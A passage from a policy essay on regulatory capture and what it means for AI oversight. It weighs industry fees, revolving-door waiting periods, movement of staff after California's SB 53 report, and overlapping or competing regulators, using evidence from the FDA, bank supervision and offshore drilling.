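Since 1992, drug companies have paid fees that let the FDA employ many more reviewers, and it has reached decisions faster. In return, the agency accepted review deadlines, which it renegotiates with the industry every five years. Daniel Carpenter and colleagues found that drugs approved shortly before a deadline were more likely to have safety problems later. Fees can therefore be a good way to fund an AI regulator, provided the companies don't get to negotiate how it works in return.

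Companies sometimes pay for government experts more directly. One expert interviewed by Wei and colleagues said some government posts depend on outside funding. Another, with experience in Congress, said technical staff can make an office less likely to support the most extreme regulation. This may be because the office is better informed, but that is hard to establish if a company or its allies pay the staff's salaries.

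### Waiting periods before changing sides

A waiting period bars officials from joining a company they regulated, or lobbying their former colleagues, for a year or two after they leave. It is meant to prevent them from favouring a future employer.

There is some evidence of that danger. Haris Tabakovic and Thomas Wollmann found that American patent examiners granted more patents to firms that later hired them. But the prospect of a private job can also make officials stricter. Ed deHaan and colleagues found that Securities and Exchange Commission lawyers who left to defend companies had often pursued their earlier cases more aggressively, perhaps to show their skill.

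Waiting periods can deter people from taking government jobs, especially in AI. Suppose an engineer earns $150,000 a year in government and could earn $500,000 at a developer. If she must wait a year before moving to the developer and finds no other work, she loses $500,000, more than three years of her government pay, so she may never take the government job. Raymond Fisman and colleagues found a similar effect in American state legislatures, where fewer new candidates stood for election after states restricted lobbying by former members.

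The report on SB 53 by Singer, Ziosi and colleagues shows how often people in this small field change employers. It names 18 writers and advisers, and its notes record new jobs for six. Cuéllar, who had also helped lead the governor's expert group, is now at Anthropic, and Ball, who advised on the report, is at OpenAI. Michael Chen is at California's Office of Emergency Services, which receives incident reports under SB 53. Two others joined Coefficient Giving, the grant-maker formerly called Open Philanthropy, and one joined the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research organisation.

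These moves show that the state, the companies it regulates and the organisations that study both hire from the same small group of people, but they are not evidence about anyone's motives or the quality of the report. A strict waiting period for everyone who advised on the law could have left California with fewer advisers, and a similar rule for people coming from companies would keep some of the best engineers out of government.

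Narrower limits on what former officials can do have fewer drawbacks. Federal law already permanently bars former officials from representing a company in a specific case they worked on, and makes many senior officials wait a year before lobbying their old agency. An AI regulator could similarly let former officials do technical work at a developer but bar them from negotiating with the regulator. It could also require a longer wait and pay departing staff during it. Someone has to check that former officials follow these rules, and one expert told Wei and colleagues that government ethics offices often know too little about the AI industry to do this well.

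### More than one regulator

If several regulators can act against the same company, capturing one of them doesn't protect it from the others. The best evidence comes from American banks. State and federal supervisors take turns inspecting many state-chartered banks on a fixed schedule, so Sumit Agarwal and colleagues could compare how both treated the same bank. Federal supervisors lowered the banks' ratings almost twice as often as state supervisors did. States with more lenient supervisors also had more bank failures.

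The second regulator therefore found problems that the first had tolerated. The researchers attributed part of the difference to state supervisors' concern for the local economy, and found no support for the idea that the supervisors hoped for jobs at the banks. Having two regulators can correct ordinary leniency as well as capture.

Another remedy is to divide the agency. *Regulatory Capture* (2026), a blog post, describes the Minerals Management Service, which oversaw American offshore drilling when an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon platform killed eleven workers in 2010. Investigators found that its staff had accepted gifts from oil companies and approved inspection reports without proper checks. The government abolished the agency and split its work among three new ones. This removed a conflict of interest, because the old agency had both regulated drilling and collected the government's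 income from it. But if only one of the new agencies checks safety, oil companies still have only one safety regulator to influence.

Some researchers want competing private regulators for AI. *Regulatory Markets* (2023), which sets out Hadfield and Clark's scheme, argues that having several regulators would give the government more sources of information, but admits that the regulators might help their clients cheat. *Both eyes open* (2023) suggests that many private regulators with overlapping duties would be harder to capture than a single public one, but its mathematical model doesn't include capture, so the argument remains untested.

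Overlap between regulators doesn't protect against capture when a company can choose its regulator. In 2007 the American mortgage lender Countrywide changed its legal status and moved from one federal bank regulator to another that was known to be more lenient and whose budget depended on fees from the firms it supervised. Congress abolished the second regulator after the financial crisis. State attorneys general don't compete for companies this way, because a developer that sells its models in one state can't choose to follow only another state's law. A developer that hires its own private regulator can switch to a more lenient one, as Countrywide did.
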